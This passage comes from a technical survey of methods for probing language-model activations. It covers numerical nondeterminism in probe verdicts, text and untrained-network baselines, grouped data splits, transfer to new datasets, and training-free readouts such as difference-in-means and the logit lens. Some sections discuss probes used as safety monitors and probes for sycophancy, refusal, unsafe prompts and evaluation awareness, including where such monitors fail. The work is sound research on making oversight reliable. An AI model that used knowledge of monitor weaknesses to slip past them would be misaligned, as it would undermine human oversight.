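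Linear probes avoid the checkpoint problem, but they can mislead in another way. Liang and colleagues give the example of a label that depends on the square of the confidence signal. A linear probe cannot compute the square, so adding it as a second input improves the prediction. The signal already determines its square, so, as with XOR, the addition increases the information the probe can use but not the total information.

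### Rounding and batch size

A probe's output can also change even when the probe, model and prompt stay the same. Computers round the result of every addition, so the order of the additions matters. With three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 and then 0.4 again gives 100, but adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8 and then a total of 101. On graphics processors, the order depends partly on the batch size, which is the number of texts processed at once. Graphics processors also use number formats that differ in how coarsely they round.

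Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, tested 768 probes on three language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The probes classified film reviews as favourable or not and text messages as spam or not. Khatri trained each probe under one batch size and number format, ran it under others, and compared its classifications of each text. Some probes read the last token of the prompt, and others read tokens the model generated afterwards.

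| Token read | Verdicts that changed, all texts (%) | Same generated tokens (%) | Different generated tokens (%) | Average change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last of prompt | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| 5th generated | 0.87 | 0.12 | 3.75 | 0.18 |
| 10th generated | 1.64 | 0.13 | 7.48 | 0.23 |
| 20th generated | 2.76 | 0.15 | 12.87 | 0.31 |

At the prompt, where both runs had identical text, only 0.076% of verdicts changed. Most of the later changes occurred because the model had generated different text. When two candidates for the next token are almost tied, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and everything after that token may differ. In bfloat16, a common format with coarse rounding, changing the batch size altered the first generated token for 2.1% of texts and the 20th for 25%. The same change altered only 0.14% of probe verdicts at the prompt,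 because few texts lie close enough to a probe's threshold for rounding to change the verdict. In the more precise float32 format, changing the batch size altered none of 201,960 verdicts.

Accuracy hides most of these changes because they cancel. With two classes, every changed verdict goes either from wrong to right or from right to wrong. If $b$ verdicts become right and $c$ become wrong among $n$ texts, then

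$$\text{change in accuracy} = \frac{b-c}{n}, \qquad \text{share of verdicts changed} = \frac{b+c}{n}.$$

At the 20th token, the averages in the table mean that about 28 verdicts per 1,000 texts changed, but the number of correct verdicts changed by only about 3. AUROC changed even less, by at most 0.05 points, because the ranking of texts stayed almost the same. This is reassuring for a study that reports averages, but less so for someone who needs to reproduce a monitor's decision to flag a particular conversation.

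These figures probably understate the problem for safety monitors, which have to work at strict thresholds on harder tasks. The batch sizes were also small, from 4 to 16. Khatri trained each probe with one seed, so the results cannot be used to compare the effect of rounding with that of retraining. The study also excludes one model's runs in float16, a format that cannot hold numbers above 65,504, because the activations in the deeper layers overflowed and contained no usable numbers.

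When the text changes, a change in the probe's verdict can be correct. Khatri's labels describe the prompt, so the correct verdict stays the same whatever the model writes next. But a monitor that classifies the model's reply should sometimes change its verdict when the reply changes. To separate errors from correct changes, an experimenter can save the generated text and rerun it through the model under one fixed configuration before applying the probe.

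## Baselines and tests on new data

A probe can score well even when the network does not represent the property the probe is meant to detect. One class may be so common that always guessing it gives high accuracy, or the wording of the texts may reveal the label. Researchers check for this by training simpler predictors on the same labels and by testing the probe on data unlike its training set.

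### Guessing and word counts

The simplest baseline always predicts the most common class. A probe that beats this baseline is not just guessing, but it may still rely on features of the text that any classifier could find.

To test for that, experimenters train a classifier on the text alone. Most use logistic regression on word counts with TF-IDF weights, which favour rare words. In one common version, a word that occurs $n$ times in a text, and appears in $N_w$ of the $N$ texts, gets the value

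$$n \cdot \ln\frac{N}{N_w}$$

A word found in 10 of 1,000 texts gets a weight of 4.6 per occurrence, and a word found in all of them gets 0. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) compares its probes for unsafe prompts with four baselines on the same data splits: single words, words plus adjacent pairs, short character sequences, and text length alone. The character classifier does best of the four, so the paper uses its score as the one to beat.

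Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, shows how much this can change a result. Kazei asked Qwen3-1.7B 784 factual questions and probed its activations at the last token of each question, before it began to answer. The prompt baselines used TF-IDF, simple features such as length and the year mentioned, the subject area, and a human rating of difficulty. These are the accuracies in percent:

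| What the probe predicts | Most common class | Best prompt baseline | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the answer will be correct | 70.0 | 80.0 | 82.4 |
| The same, for obscure facts only | 66.7 | 83.0 | 80.5 |
| Whether the question is about events after the model's training | 62.2 | 95.2 | 98.2 |
| Whether the model will refuse or give a wrong answer | 73.2 | 82.0 | 89.4 |

The correctness probe is 12.4 points better than guessing but only 2.4 points better than the best prompt baseline, a margin smaller than the spread between test folds (3.1 points). That baseline uses a difficulty rating that is not part of the question's text. Without the rating, the best baseline scores 77.9%, and the probe's margin is 4.5 points. But the probe's score is the best of 29 layers, so a margin of a point or two could arise by chance. The refusal probe's margin is 7.4 points, about four times the spread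 between its test folds.

The same baseline removed much less of the margin for Llama 3.2 3B than for Qwen3-1.7B. On class-balanced samples from the public question sets PopQA and TriviaQA, the correctness probe for Llama beat the best prompt baseline by 24.9 and 21.3 points, while the probe for Qwen beat it by 4.4 and 9.6 points.

How much a probe improves on word statistics also depends on the property. In *From Encoding to Generation* (2026), a probe recognised ten emotions with 63.6% accuracy, compared with 54.6% for TF-IDF and 10% for chance. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) found that word counts detected sycophantic responses with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.97, only 0.01 to 0.08 below the probes. For sentiment, *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* reports 0.97 for a probe and 0.83 for TF-IDF, which does not easily capture that "not bad" is praise. A probe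 for high-stakes conversations also did much better than word statistics in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025).

Beating a word-count baseline shows only that the probe found more than that classifier could, since a powerful enough text classifier with enough data could match any probe. The baseline also needs enough labeled examples. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, a TF-IDF baseline detected toxicity with an AUROC of 0.904 when trained on about 5,000 examples, but 0.836 when trained on 500.

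A probe and the text baseline it is compared with should also have access to the same text. *Why2Speak* (2026) found that probes barely beat TF-IDF before a model had reasoned about its decision and clearly beat it afterwards. But the TF-IDF baseline used only the prompt, while the later activations also reflected the reasoning the model had written. A text classifier given that reasoning might have narrowed the gap.

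### An untrained network

Another baseline runs the same probe on a copy of the network with random weights. If the probe does equally well there, the network's design and the probe's own learning are enough to explain the score without any contribution from the network's training.

Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, compared probes on trained and untrained LSTMs, a type of network common before transformers. Their MLP probes predicted parts of speech and supertags, a set of 1,327 labels that describe how a word combines with its neighbours. When trained on all the labelled sentences, probes on the untrained network scored only 3 points below those on the best trained network for parts of speech and 8 points below for supertags.

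When probes were trained on only 1% of the sentences, the best trained network lost 2 points of accuracy on parts of speech and 9 on supertags. The untrained network fell below a baseline that gives each word its most frequent tag (62.3% accurate on supertags). Zhang and Bowman suspected that, with plenty of labels, the probe could work out the neighbouring words from the untrained activations and memorise which combinations go with which tags. To test this, they trained probes to name a nearby word, and the untrained network did better than every trained one.

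So a small gap between trained and untrained networks can mean that the probe had enough data to learn the task itself. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) makes the related point that, in image models, a linear probe can eventually read out the property from a rich enough set of features, even random ones. Comparing the trained and untrained networks at several sizes of the probe's training set makes it easier to tell when the probe is learning the task itself. An untrained network also preserves most of the information about the text's wording, so doing better than an untrained network does not replace comparison with a text baseline.

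### A smaller model that did not produce the behaviour

Text classifiers may miss cues that take some understanding to detect, such as ambiguity in a request. A smaller language model can detect some of these. If its activations predict what a larger model will do, the prompts must contain clues to that behavior, or the two models must share a tendency.

Jalal-Kamali (2026) used this baseline in *From Behavior to Mechanism* to study when Llama-3.3-70B asks for clarification. The 100 prompts asked for something mildly at odds with common values, usually the wrong tone for a situation. Llama asked a clarifying question on 42 and did something else, usually answering, on the other 58. A panel of other language models supplied the labels by majority vote.

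The probe was logistic regression on the 8,192 coordinates of the last prompt token's activation, at every fourth layer. Jalal-Kamali measured balanced accuracy by five-fold cross-validation and chose the penalty strength by a second cross-validation inside each training fold. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on the two classes, so guessing gives 0.5 even though the classes are unequal in size.

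Balanced accuracy was 0.63 at layer 0, reached 0.74 by layer 20, and stayed between 0.83 and 0.87 from layer 36 to layer 76, with a peak of 0.866. Jalal-Kamali also shuffled the labels 200 times and repeated the whole procedure each time. From layer 16 on, the score with the real labels was higher than all 200 scores with shuffled labels, which gives a p-value of 1/201, or about 0.005.

The shuffled runs make chance an unlikely explanation, but they don't rule out that the probe detects how ambiguous the prompt is. Jalal-Kamali therefore trained the same kind of probe on Llama-3.2-1B, which did not generate the responses. That probe scored 0.72 at the deepest layer tested, which is 22 points above guessing, or 60% of the 70B probe's 36.6-point margin.

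The remaining 14.6 points are the better estimate of what is specific to the large model, but with only 100 prompts, a rough 95% interval for the gap runs from 4 to 26 points, treating the two scores as independent. As Jalal-Kamali notes, the gap may also exist just because the larger model extracts more detail from the same prompt. A model of similar size that rarely asks for clarification would be a stronger control, because it could extract as much detail.

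### Splitting by group

All of these comparisons assume that the test examples are new to the probe. A random split often breaks this assumption when a dataset contains several versions of the same item. For example, if each item has ten versions and 80% of the examples go to the training set, the chance that none of the other nine versions of a test example is in the training set is about $0.2^9$, or one in two million. This overlap between training and test data is called leakage, and it inflates the score if versions of the same item share a label.

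Leakage can also lower a score. In *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, Yen (2026) trained probes to detect when a passage contradicts what a language model learned in training. Each example came in two nearly identical versions, one with a contradiction and one without. A random split often put one version in the training set and the other in the test set, so the training example most similar to a test example had the opposite label. Accuracy at layer 8 was 24.4%, well below chance. It rose to 56% when Yen kept both versions on the same side of the split.

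The remedy is to assign whole groups to one side of the split. The right group depends on the data:

- Yu and colleagues held out one type of scenario at a time, such as all the stories set in a company, so that the probe could not rely on recurring story templates.
- *Represented but misread* (2026), which probes for who wrote a text, held out whole groups of sources. It also shuffled labels only within those groups for its control.
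- *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) split by question, after finding that related rows on both sides of a split had inflated an earlier paper's results. It also resampled whole questions when computing confidence intervals, because several answers to one question are not independent evidence.

*Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) recommends using a fixed function of each group's name to assign it to a side of the split, so that groups don't change sides when the dataset grows. It also warns that balancing topics does not remove leakage. On its homepage data, balancing fixed the topic problem but left related rows on both sides of the split, and the AUROC was 0.86, compared with an independent estimate of 0.75. A probe for captions had an AUROC of 0.996, which fell to 0.730 once both classes had the same formatting. Grouped splitting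 would not have caught that error, because the formatting differed between the classes in every group.

Grouping sometimes makes little difference. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, keeping all variants of a problem together changed the AUROC by at most 0.003 in five models. Kazei's questions came from 21 templated files, and questions from the same file could land in different folds, so near-duplicates may have helped both the probe and the prompt baselines.

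### New datasets, corpora and tasks

A grouped split still takes its training and test examples from the same dataset. To see whether a probe works beyond that dataset, experimenters test it on another one without retraining it.

Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, did this for probes that predict how reliable a model's answer is. They trained over 2,000 probes, most of them on 1,800 examples each, and tested them on six datasets. Three have short answers, averaging about 2 words, and three have long ones, averaging about 38. The score is the prediction-rejection ratio. It measures how quickly the average quality of the remaining answers rises as one discards the answers the probe trusts least:

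$$\mathrm{PRR} = \frac{A_{\text{probe}} - A_{\text{random}}}{A_{\text{perfect}} - A_{\text{random}}}$$

Each $A$ is the area under the curve of average quality for one order of discarding. A perfect order gives 1 and a random one gives 0. These are the results for an MLP probe on Llama-3.1-8B:

| Training data | Short answers, middle layer | Short answers, last layer | Long answers, middle layer |
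|---|---|---|---|
| The test dataset's own training set | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.32 |
| Nine other datasets | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| One other dataset, same task | 0.26 | −0.12 | 0.07 |
| Several datasets, different task | 0.35 | −0.14 | 0.12 |
| One dataset, different task | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.04 |

In the "different task" rows, probes tested on question answering were trained on summarisation, and vice versa. On short answers, the probability the model assigned to its own answer scored 0.57 without any training. The middle-layer probe beat this only on the dataset it was trained on. On long answers, the probability was useless (−0.01), as were most of the transferred probes.

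The settings are not cleanly ordered by difficulty. Training on one dataset from the same task transferred worse to short answers than training on a different task. Stacey and colleagues acknowledge that changing the dataset also changes the subject, answer length and difficulty. The scores in the table come from single training runs. Across five seeds, the different-task score on one dataset had a standard deviation of 0.10.

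TheLLM-grading method also affected the results. The table uses AlignScore, a program that checks whether an answer agrees with a reference. When GPT-5 graded the test answers instead, the middle-layer probe's different-task score on short answers rose from 0.35 to 0.48. Another probe was trained on GPT-5's grades and tested on the same dataset, PubMedQA, which contains medical questions with long answers. It scored 0.69 against GPT-5's grades but −0.08 against AlignScore. Part of an apparent failure to transfer may therefore come from a grading method that measures something else.

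Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026), in *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, tested whether probes can predict a writer's language proficiency from the activations of seven language models. They used 6,049 learner essays from nine corpora in seven languages. They scored the probes with quadratic weighted kappa, which measures agreement with the official level and penalises large errors more than small ones. A score of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

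| Predictor | Test essays from the same corpora | Test essays from a held-out corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Probes, average | 0.587 | 0.379 |
| Essay, sentence and word length | 0.446 | 0.336 |

The probes' lead over three length measures shrank from 0.141 to 0.043. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan conclude that the probes had learned features of each corpus, such as its topic and language. Recognising the corpus would help a probe predict the level, since about 96% of the Italian essays are at A2 or B1, while 76% of one English corpus is at B2 or above. But the corpora also assign levels differently, some by averaging several raters and another by the course a student attended, so even a probe that measured proficiency perfectly would agree less with the assigned levels when the standard changed.

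In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained linear probes on Llama-3.1-8B to separate true from false statements about cities. In layers 4 to 10, a probe trained on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" had an AUROC near 0 on negated ones such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". One explanation is that the probe detects whether the city and country match, since a match makes a negated statement false. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked on both affirmative and negated statements.

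Probes failed on harder tasks even in later layers. At layer 25, a probe trained on claims about how many of two cities are in a country had an AUROC of only 0.57 on the same kind of claim about five cities. The five-city claims are harder because they require keeping a count instead of just checking each city. Probes trained on bare statements often did worse, too, when the prompt first asked whether the statement was correct.

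Some frozen probes still work on new data. *Legible Failures* (2026) uses one to detect when a model confuses which item in its prompt belongs with which. The probe outperformed the model's own confidence in all six models when the vocabulary, the filler text or the amount of interference changed, and in five of them with two changes at once.

### Lost information and misplaced boundaries

When a frozen probe fails on new data, the information may have disappeared, or it may be in a place where the probe does not look. Suppose a probe scores each activation by its first coordinate and reports the property when the score is above 0. In the training data, examples with the property are at (1, 0) and those without it are at (−1, 0). New data could differ in several ways:

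| Change | With property | Without property | Old probe: accuracy | Old probe: AUROC | Refitted probe: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift | (4, 0) | (2, 0) | 50% | 1.0 | 100% |
| Reversal | (−1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0% | 0.0 | 100% |
| Rotation | (0, 1) | (0, −1) | 50% | 0.5 | 100% |
| Loss | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 50% | 0.5 | 50% |

After a shift, the probe needs only a new threshold. A reversal produces an AUROC near 0, as it did with the negated statements. But the old probe gives the same scores after a rotation as after a complete loss, so the experimenter has to train a new probe on the new data to tell the two apart.

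*Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough* (2026) studies robot-control models and reports three scores: a probe trained and tested on familiar scenes, the same probe tested on altered scenes, and a new probe trained and tested on the altered scenes. For the position of the robot's hand, the original probe on altered scenes had the worst score in 96.6% of comparisons. The new probe recovered part of the lost accuracy, which suggests that much of the information was still present but encoded differently.

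The other transfer tests show the same pattern. On the five-city claims, a probe trained on those claims reached an AUROC of 0.82, compared with 0.57 for the transferred probe. Stacey and colleagues also found that linear probes could predict answer quality when trained and tested on the same dataset.

Further training of the network can move information too. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), continued training made existing probes fail, but a linear map plus a shift restored their performance in all nine cases. Fitting the map required no labels, only activations from the same inputs before and after training. A different training objective in the same study destroyed information, since newly trained probes also lost accuracy.

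The refitted probe may also score poorly because it has too little data, because reading the property now takes a nonlinear probe, or because the new inputs contain less information about the property. In *How High Is 0.6?* (2026), probes explained 64% of the variation in a quantity on familiar data and 40% on new data. The network may represent the quantity less well on the new data, or the new inputs may determine it less precisely. The study therefore estimates the best score possible from those inputs before it compares the probes' scores.

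A good score from the refitted probe can also mislead, because the probe may have found a new shortcut, so researchers have to rerun baselines on the new data. Yen asked a language model to break biographies with altered dates into separate claims, and tested whether a probe could detect when the model had restored the true year. New probes trained on these claims had AUROCs of 0.98 to 1.00, but they also reached 1.00 on a control that only required telling two versions of the biographies apart.

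Even a probe that scores well on new data needs to be compared with a baseline, such as random directions. Yen's original probe, trained on a different kind of conflict, had an AUROC of 0.84 on the restored years at layer 25, but the top 2.5% of random directions at that layer scored 0.91 or more. After correction for testing 21 layers, the probe was significantly better than random directions only at the last layer, where it scored 0.98, and only with some ways of drawing those directions.

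For a monitor already in use, a misplaced boundary is as harmful as lost information until someone corrects it, but changing the probe can fix it. A new threshold may need only a few labelled examples, while a new direction needs a new training set. If the information is gone from the activations, no probe can recover it.

### What improves transfer

Stacey and colleagues found that several choices with little effect on familiar data mattered a great deal on new data. They averaged these results over Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B on three datasets:

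| Choice | Same dataset | Different task |
|---|---|---|
| Middle layer, average of answer tokens | 0.58 | 0.25 |
| Last layer, average of answer tokens | 0.52 | −0.05 |
| Middle layer, last answer token | 0.57 | 0.09 |

Middle layers are a sensible default, but other layers sometimes work better. One of the six models in a follow-up test did better with later layers, and Yen's strongest result came from the last layer. In the proficiency study, no layer was consistently best on held-out corpora.

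Adding a hidden layer to the MLP, or replacing the MLP with a small transformer, did not raise the different-task score. A linear probe trained by gradient descent scored 0.26, as good as the MLP, but one whose weights were computed exactly scored 0.05. An exact solution can fit the noise in the training labels, while gradient descent may stop before fitting that noise. Quadrupling the training data raised Llama's different-task score only from 0.30 to 0.32.

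Variety in the training data is more promising, though the evidence is mixed. For short answers, probes trained on nine datasets transferred better than probes trained on one, with the same total number of examples. But the proficiency probes trained on eight corpora and did poorly on the ninth. Asking the model to judge correctness can also help, provided the probe's training prompts include the same instruction. Without this instruction, the probes that Poulis and colleagues trained on two-step arithmetic transferred only weakly to statements about cities. With it, they separated true statements from false ones with an average AUROC of 0.96.

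Stacey and colleagues also tried shifting weight from the probe to the model's own answer probability as activations get farther from the training data. On short answers, this method scored 0.57 for Llama in the three most distant settings, the same as the answer probability alone. It did not help with long answers, for which that probability is uninformative.

How well probes work on new data depends partly on the language model being probed. Kazei trained correctness probes on each of three question sets and tested them on the other two without refitting. For Llama 3.2 3B, the average margin over guessing fell only from 18.9 points to 15.2. With the same method, the transferred probes for Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma 2 2B did worse than guessing on average.

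## How training-free methods read activations

A trained probe's score depends partly on how its training went. Zhou and Srikumar (2021) retrained the same classifier several times to distinguish the meanings of prepositions in *DIRECTPROBE*, and its accuracy varied by as much as 8%. A training-free method avoids this variation because it computes its answer directly instead of adjusting weights step by step to reduce a loss. Training-free methods can still use labels. For example, *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026) calls the difference between two class averages a training-free probe, although computing the averages requires labelled questions.

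| What the method needs | Methods |
|---|---|
| Labelled examples | Difference in means, linear discriminant, nearest centroid, nearest neighbour, Probeless, DirectProbe |
| Contrasting prompts | Difference in means over prompt pairs, principal component of the pair differences |
| Only the network | Logit lens, which uses the output layer, and perturbed masking, which reruns the network with words hidden |

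### Class averages and nearest examples

To get a difference-in-means direction, an experimenter averages the activations of each class and subtracts:

$$d = \mu^+ - \mu^-$$

The score of a new activation $x$ is $d \cdot x$. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) probes whether a model will follow its system instructions or its user, and sets the threshold for classifying scores at the midpoint between the two averages.

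With that threshold, the method is the same as a nearest-centroid rule, which gives $x$ the label of the closest class average. If $m$ is the midpoint, then

$$\lVert x - \mu^- \rVert^2 - \lVert x - \mu^+ \rVert^2 = 2\, d \cdot (x - m)$$

so $x$ is closer to the positive average exactly when its score is above the midpoint's. The nearest-centroid rule also works with more than two classes. The cosine probe that Tyagi and Heimersheim used for rare misbehaviour is a version of it that compares angles instead of distances.

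A nearest-neighbour rule gives $x$ the label of the closest labelled activation, or the most common label among the closest few, without averaging each class. In the earlier XOR example, both classes have the same average, (0.5, 0.5), so $d$ is zero and the difference in means can't distinguish them. A nearest-neighbour rule with all four points labelled classifies every activation near them correctly.

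Training-free methods can still have high capacity. A one-nearest-neighbour rule fits any labels on its own examples, even random ones, as long as identical activations have the same label. If the labelled and test sentences share words, the rule could also do well on Hewitt and Liang's control task, so it needs the same controls as an MLP probe.

Class averages are also estimates. Suppose activations have 4,096 independent coordinates with variance 1, and the true class averages are 5 units apart. With $n$ examples per class, the estimated difference contains noise with a squared length of about $4096 \times 2/n$. For $n = 16$ that is 512, and the cosine similarity between the estimated and true directions is about $5/\sqrt{25 + 512} = 0.22$. For $n = 1{,}000$ it is about 0.87. Real coordinates are correlated, so the numbers will differ, but a direction computed from a handful of texts can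 be mostly noise even without an optimiser.

Contrasting prompts, like the 16 pairs in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, reduce this noise because whatever the two prompts in a pair share largely cancels in the subtraction. The experimenter knows which prompt in each pair has the property, so the pairs are already labeled. Anything else that differs consistently within the pairs, such as a word that recurs on only one side, also becomes part of the direction.

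### The mean difference and the linear discriminant

The mean difference ignores how much activations vary within each class. The linear discriminant corrects for this using the within-class covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records the variance of each coordinate and how the coordinates vary together:

$$w = \Sigma^{-1} d$$

The correction gives noisy coordinates less weight and uses correlated coordinates to cancel noise. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, prove that logistic regression finds the same direction when data is unlimited and both classes have the same covariance. They still prefer the uncorrected mean difference as a guess at how the network represents a property. For example, if another feature's direction overlaps with the truth direction, logistic regression tilts away from the truth direction to avoid interference. The mean difference still points along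 the truth direction if the other feature varies independently of truth.

Two small examples show when the correction helps a classifier. Both have two equally common classes with Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions and the same covariance. With the threshold at the midpoint, a direction $w$ has an accuracy of

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{w \cdot d}{2\sqrt{w^\top \Sigma\, w}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution below $z$.

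In the first example, $d = (1, 0)$, both variances are 1, and the coordinates have a correlation of 0.8. Only the first coordinate's mean differs between the classes, but the second coordinate contains much of the same noise. The mean difference uses only the first coordinate, and its accuracy is $\Phi(0.5)$, or 69%. The discriminant points along $(1, -0.8)$. Subtracting 0.8 times the second coordinate reduces the variance of the score from 1 to 0.36 without changing the gap between the class means, so accuracy rises to 80%.

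Now suppose the correlation is $-0.8$ in the test data. The mean difference doesn't use the second coordinate, so it is still 69% accurate. The discriminant's subtraction now adds noise, which raises the variance of its score to 2.92 and lowers its accuracy to 62%.

In the second example, $d = (1, 1)$ and the coordinates are uncorrelated, with variances 1 and 9. The mean difference weights both coordinates equally, so it includes all the noise from the second. The discriminant points along $(1, \tfrac{1}{9})$, which gives the second coordinate much less weight. If the classes stop differing in the second coordinate at test time but their midpoint stays the same, both directions lose accuracy. The mean difference loses more because it gives that coordinate more weight.

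| Example | Test data | Mean difference | Discriminant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated noise | Same as training | 69% | 80% |
| Correlated noise | Correlation reversed | 69% | 62% |
| Unequal noise | Same as training | 62% | 70% |
| Unequal noise | No class difference in the noisy coordinate | 56% | 68% |

Neither direction is always more robust. The discriminant is vulnerable to changes in the correlations it uses to cancel noise, and the mean difference is vulnerable when a noisy coordinate stops carrying the property. Marks and Tegmark use the discriminant on held-out statements from the same dataset and the plain mean difference on other datasets. That rule would work for the first example but lose 12 points in the second.

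The discriminant also adds a setting to choose. With fewer examples than coordinates, the estimated covariance matrix has no inverse. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* therefore adds a constant $\lambda$ to every variance:

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1} d$$

Increasing $\lambda$ weakens the covariance correction and moves the direction toward the mean difference. The best value depends on the scale of the activations. The average variance per coordinate was about 0.01 in a Llama model and between 4,000 and 7,000 in a Gemma model, so the same $\lambda$ could outweigh the covariance in the Llama model and have almost no effect in the Gemma model. The study therefore expresses $\lambda$ as a multiple of that average.

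*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) instead computes the discriminant using only the 200 directions along which activations vary most. The stated reason is that coordinates outnumber training examples, but the paper reports 2,304 coordinates and 10,000 examples per concept. The number of examples would therefore not by itself prevent matrix inversion, though using fewer directions could still make the estimate more stable.

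### Ranking neurons without a probe

Some researchers want to know which individual coordinates, or neurons, carry a property. One common approach trains a linear probe and ranks neurons by the size of their weights, but the ranking then depends on the probe. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, propose an alternative called Probeless. It computes the average activation $q(z)$ for each label $z$ and gives neuron $k$ the score

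$$r_k = \sum_{z,\,z'} \lvert q(z)_k - q(z')_k \rvert$$

The neuron with the highest score comes first. Suppose a neuron's averages for past, present and future verbs are 0, 1 and 2. The differences between them are 1, 1 and 2, which add up to 4. Another neuron with averages of 0, 0 and 1.5 has differences that add up to 3, so it ranks lower. (The formula counts each pair twice, which doesn't affect the order.)

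Antverg and Belinkov applied this to the 768 neurons in a layer of multilingual BERT. In a middle layer, the top 100 neurons for grammatical number in Spanish and the top 100 in French had 70 in common, compared with 13 expected by chance. Rankings dominated by noise would be unlikely to overlap this much.

Like the mean difference, Probeless doesn't account for variation within a class. In the second Gaussian example, it would rank the two coordinates equally, although the first separates the classes much better. It also scores each neuron alone, so its scores miss the contribution of a neuron that helps only by cancelling another's noise, like the second coordinate in the first example.

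### Merging examples into clusters

DirectProbe, the method that Zhou and Srikumar introduced in 2021, describes how the labels are arranged in the activation space. It relies on convex hulls. In two dimensions, the convex hull of a set of points is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. If the hulls of two groups don't overlap, a flat boundary can separate the groups. The procedure is as follows:

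1. Treat each labelled activation as its own cluster.
2. Find the two closest clusters with the same label, measured between their averages.
3. Merge them if the hull of the combined cluster doesn't overlap any cluster with a different label. Otherwise, rule out that merger.
4. Repeat until no mergers are left to try.

On the four XOR points, the method can first merge (1, 0) with (0, 1), because the line between them touches neither of the other points. It then can't merge (0, 0) with (1, 1), because the line between those two crosses the first line at (0.5, 0.5). This leaves three clusters for two labels, which shows that no linear probe can fit the data.

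Zhou and Srikumar use the clusters in two ways. First, they count them. If there is one cluster per label, flat boundaries can separate every pair of labels. For a part-of-speech task with 17 labels, they found 17 clusters in four of five sets of activations. In the fifth, from the model RoBERTa-large, they found 1,487, but a linear classifier still fitted 99.97% of that training set. A large count therefore doesn't mean the labels are far from linearly separable, because a few misplaced points inside a label's hull can keep many clusters from merging.

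A low cluster count can also be misleading when there are few examples. BERT's activations have 768 coordinates, so with 769 examples or fewer, DirectProbe would normally find one cluster per label even if the labels were random.

They also measure the gaps between clusters, since a wider gap leaves room for more boundaries that fit the data. On one task, deciding how two nouns in a sentence are related, they divided the range of distances between labels into three equal parts. The part with the shortest distances contained 20 of the 45 label pairs but 93% of the best classifier's errors. However, doubling every activation would double every gap without making any label easier to separate, so comparing gaps between networks requires a common scale.

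DirectProbe can classify a new activation by giving it the label of the nearest cluster. Although it is described as working "without classifiers", it still involves fitting. It checks for overlap by solving a linear program that searches for a separating boundary, and it measures each gap by fitting a linear support vector machine, a classifier that finds the widest margin between two groups. Both are convex optimisation problems, so the results don't depend on a random start.

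### Hiding words to find sentence structure

Perturbed masking needs no labels to produce its output. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Perturbed Masking*, designed it for BERT, which learned to fill in hidden words. It measures how much word $j$ affects the network's representation of word $i$:

1. Hide word $i$ and record the activation at its position.
2. Hide word $j$ as well and record the activation at position $i$ again.
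3. Take the distance between the two activations as the impact of $j$ on $i$.

Repeating this for every pair of words gives a table of impacts. A standard algorithm then finds the tree of grammatical dependencies with the highest total impact. A ten-word sentence takes 55 runs of the network, ten with one word hidden and 45 with two. Each pair needs only one run with both words hidden, because that run is used to measure the impact in both directions.

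In a sentence ending "this will be a little different", the word "different" had a strong impact on the words before it in that phrase. The standard grammatical analysis also treats "different" as the word they all depend on. But two words can affect each other because they often occur together, even if neither depends on the other grammatically. The tree algorithm also returns a tree whether or not the network represents grammar.

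Wu and colleagues also gave the algorithm the correct root of each tree, the one word that depends on no other. They gave the baselines the same information, so the comparison is fair, but the scores do not come from a completely unsupervised method.

### Reading a layer through the output layer

At the end of a language model, an output matrix turns the last activation into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same step to an earlier layer:

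$$p_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_{\text{out}}\, \mathrm{norm}(h_\ell)\big)$$

Here norm is the model's final rescaling step, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. The post *interpreting GPT* introduced the method on GPT-2. The largest version of GPT-2 turns 1,600 activation values into scores for 50,257 tokens. Early layers gave nonsense or simple guesses, such as a word of the right part of speech. By the middle layers, the guesses were often close to the final prediction.

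The lens can work because each layer only adds to the running vector, which makes it easy for a network to use the same coordinates throughout. But if a network rotated its activations at one layer and undid the rotation at a later one, the lens would give nonsense between those layers. So when the lens fails, that is weak evidence that the information is missing.

The lens also reads only information that is already in the form of a prediction. In one test, a passage used the phrase "when people say plasma" and then repeated "when people say". GPT-2 correctly predicted "plasma" the second time, but the lens ranked that token low until the last few layers. The network must have kept enough information to copy the earlier word, but in a form or position that the lens did not read.

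An experimenter can read a chosen property by combining rows of the output matrix into a direction. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) does this by contrasting two hand-picked sets of tokens. One set contains openers such as "Unfortunately", which tend to come before a refusal to answer, and the other contains openers such as "The", which tend to come before a definite claim. The method needs no example activations, but the choice of tokens takes the place of labels.

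*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that the logit lens failed to give plausible predictions on models such as BLOOM and GPT-Neo. The paper's replacement, the tuned lens, learns a linear map and a shift for each layer, so it requires training.

### Why contrast-consistent search is still trained

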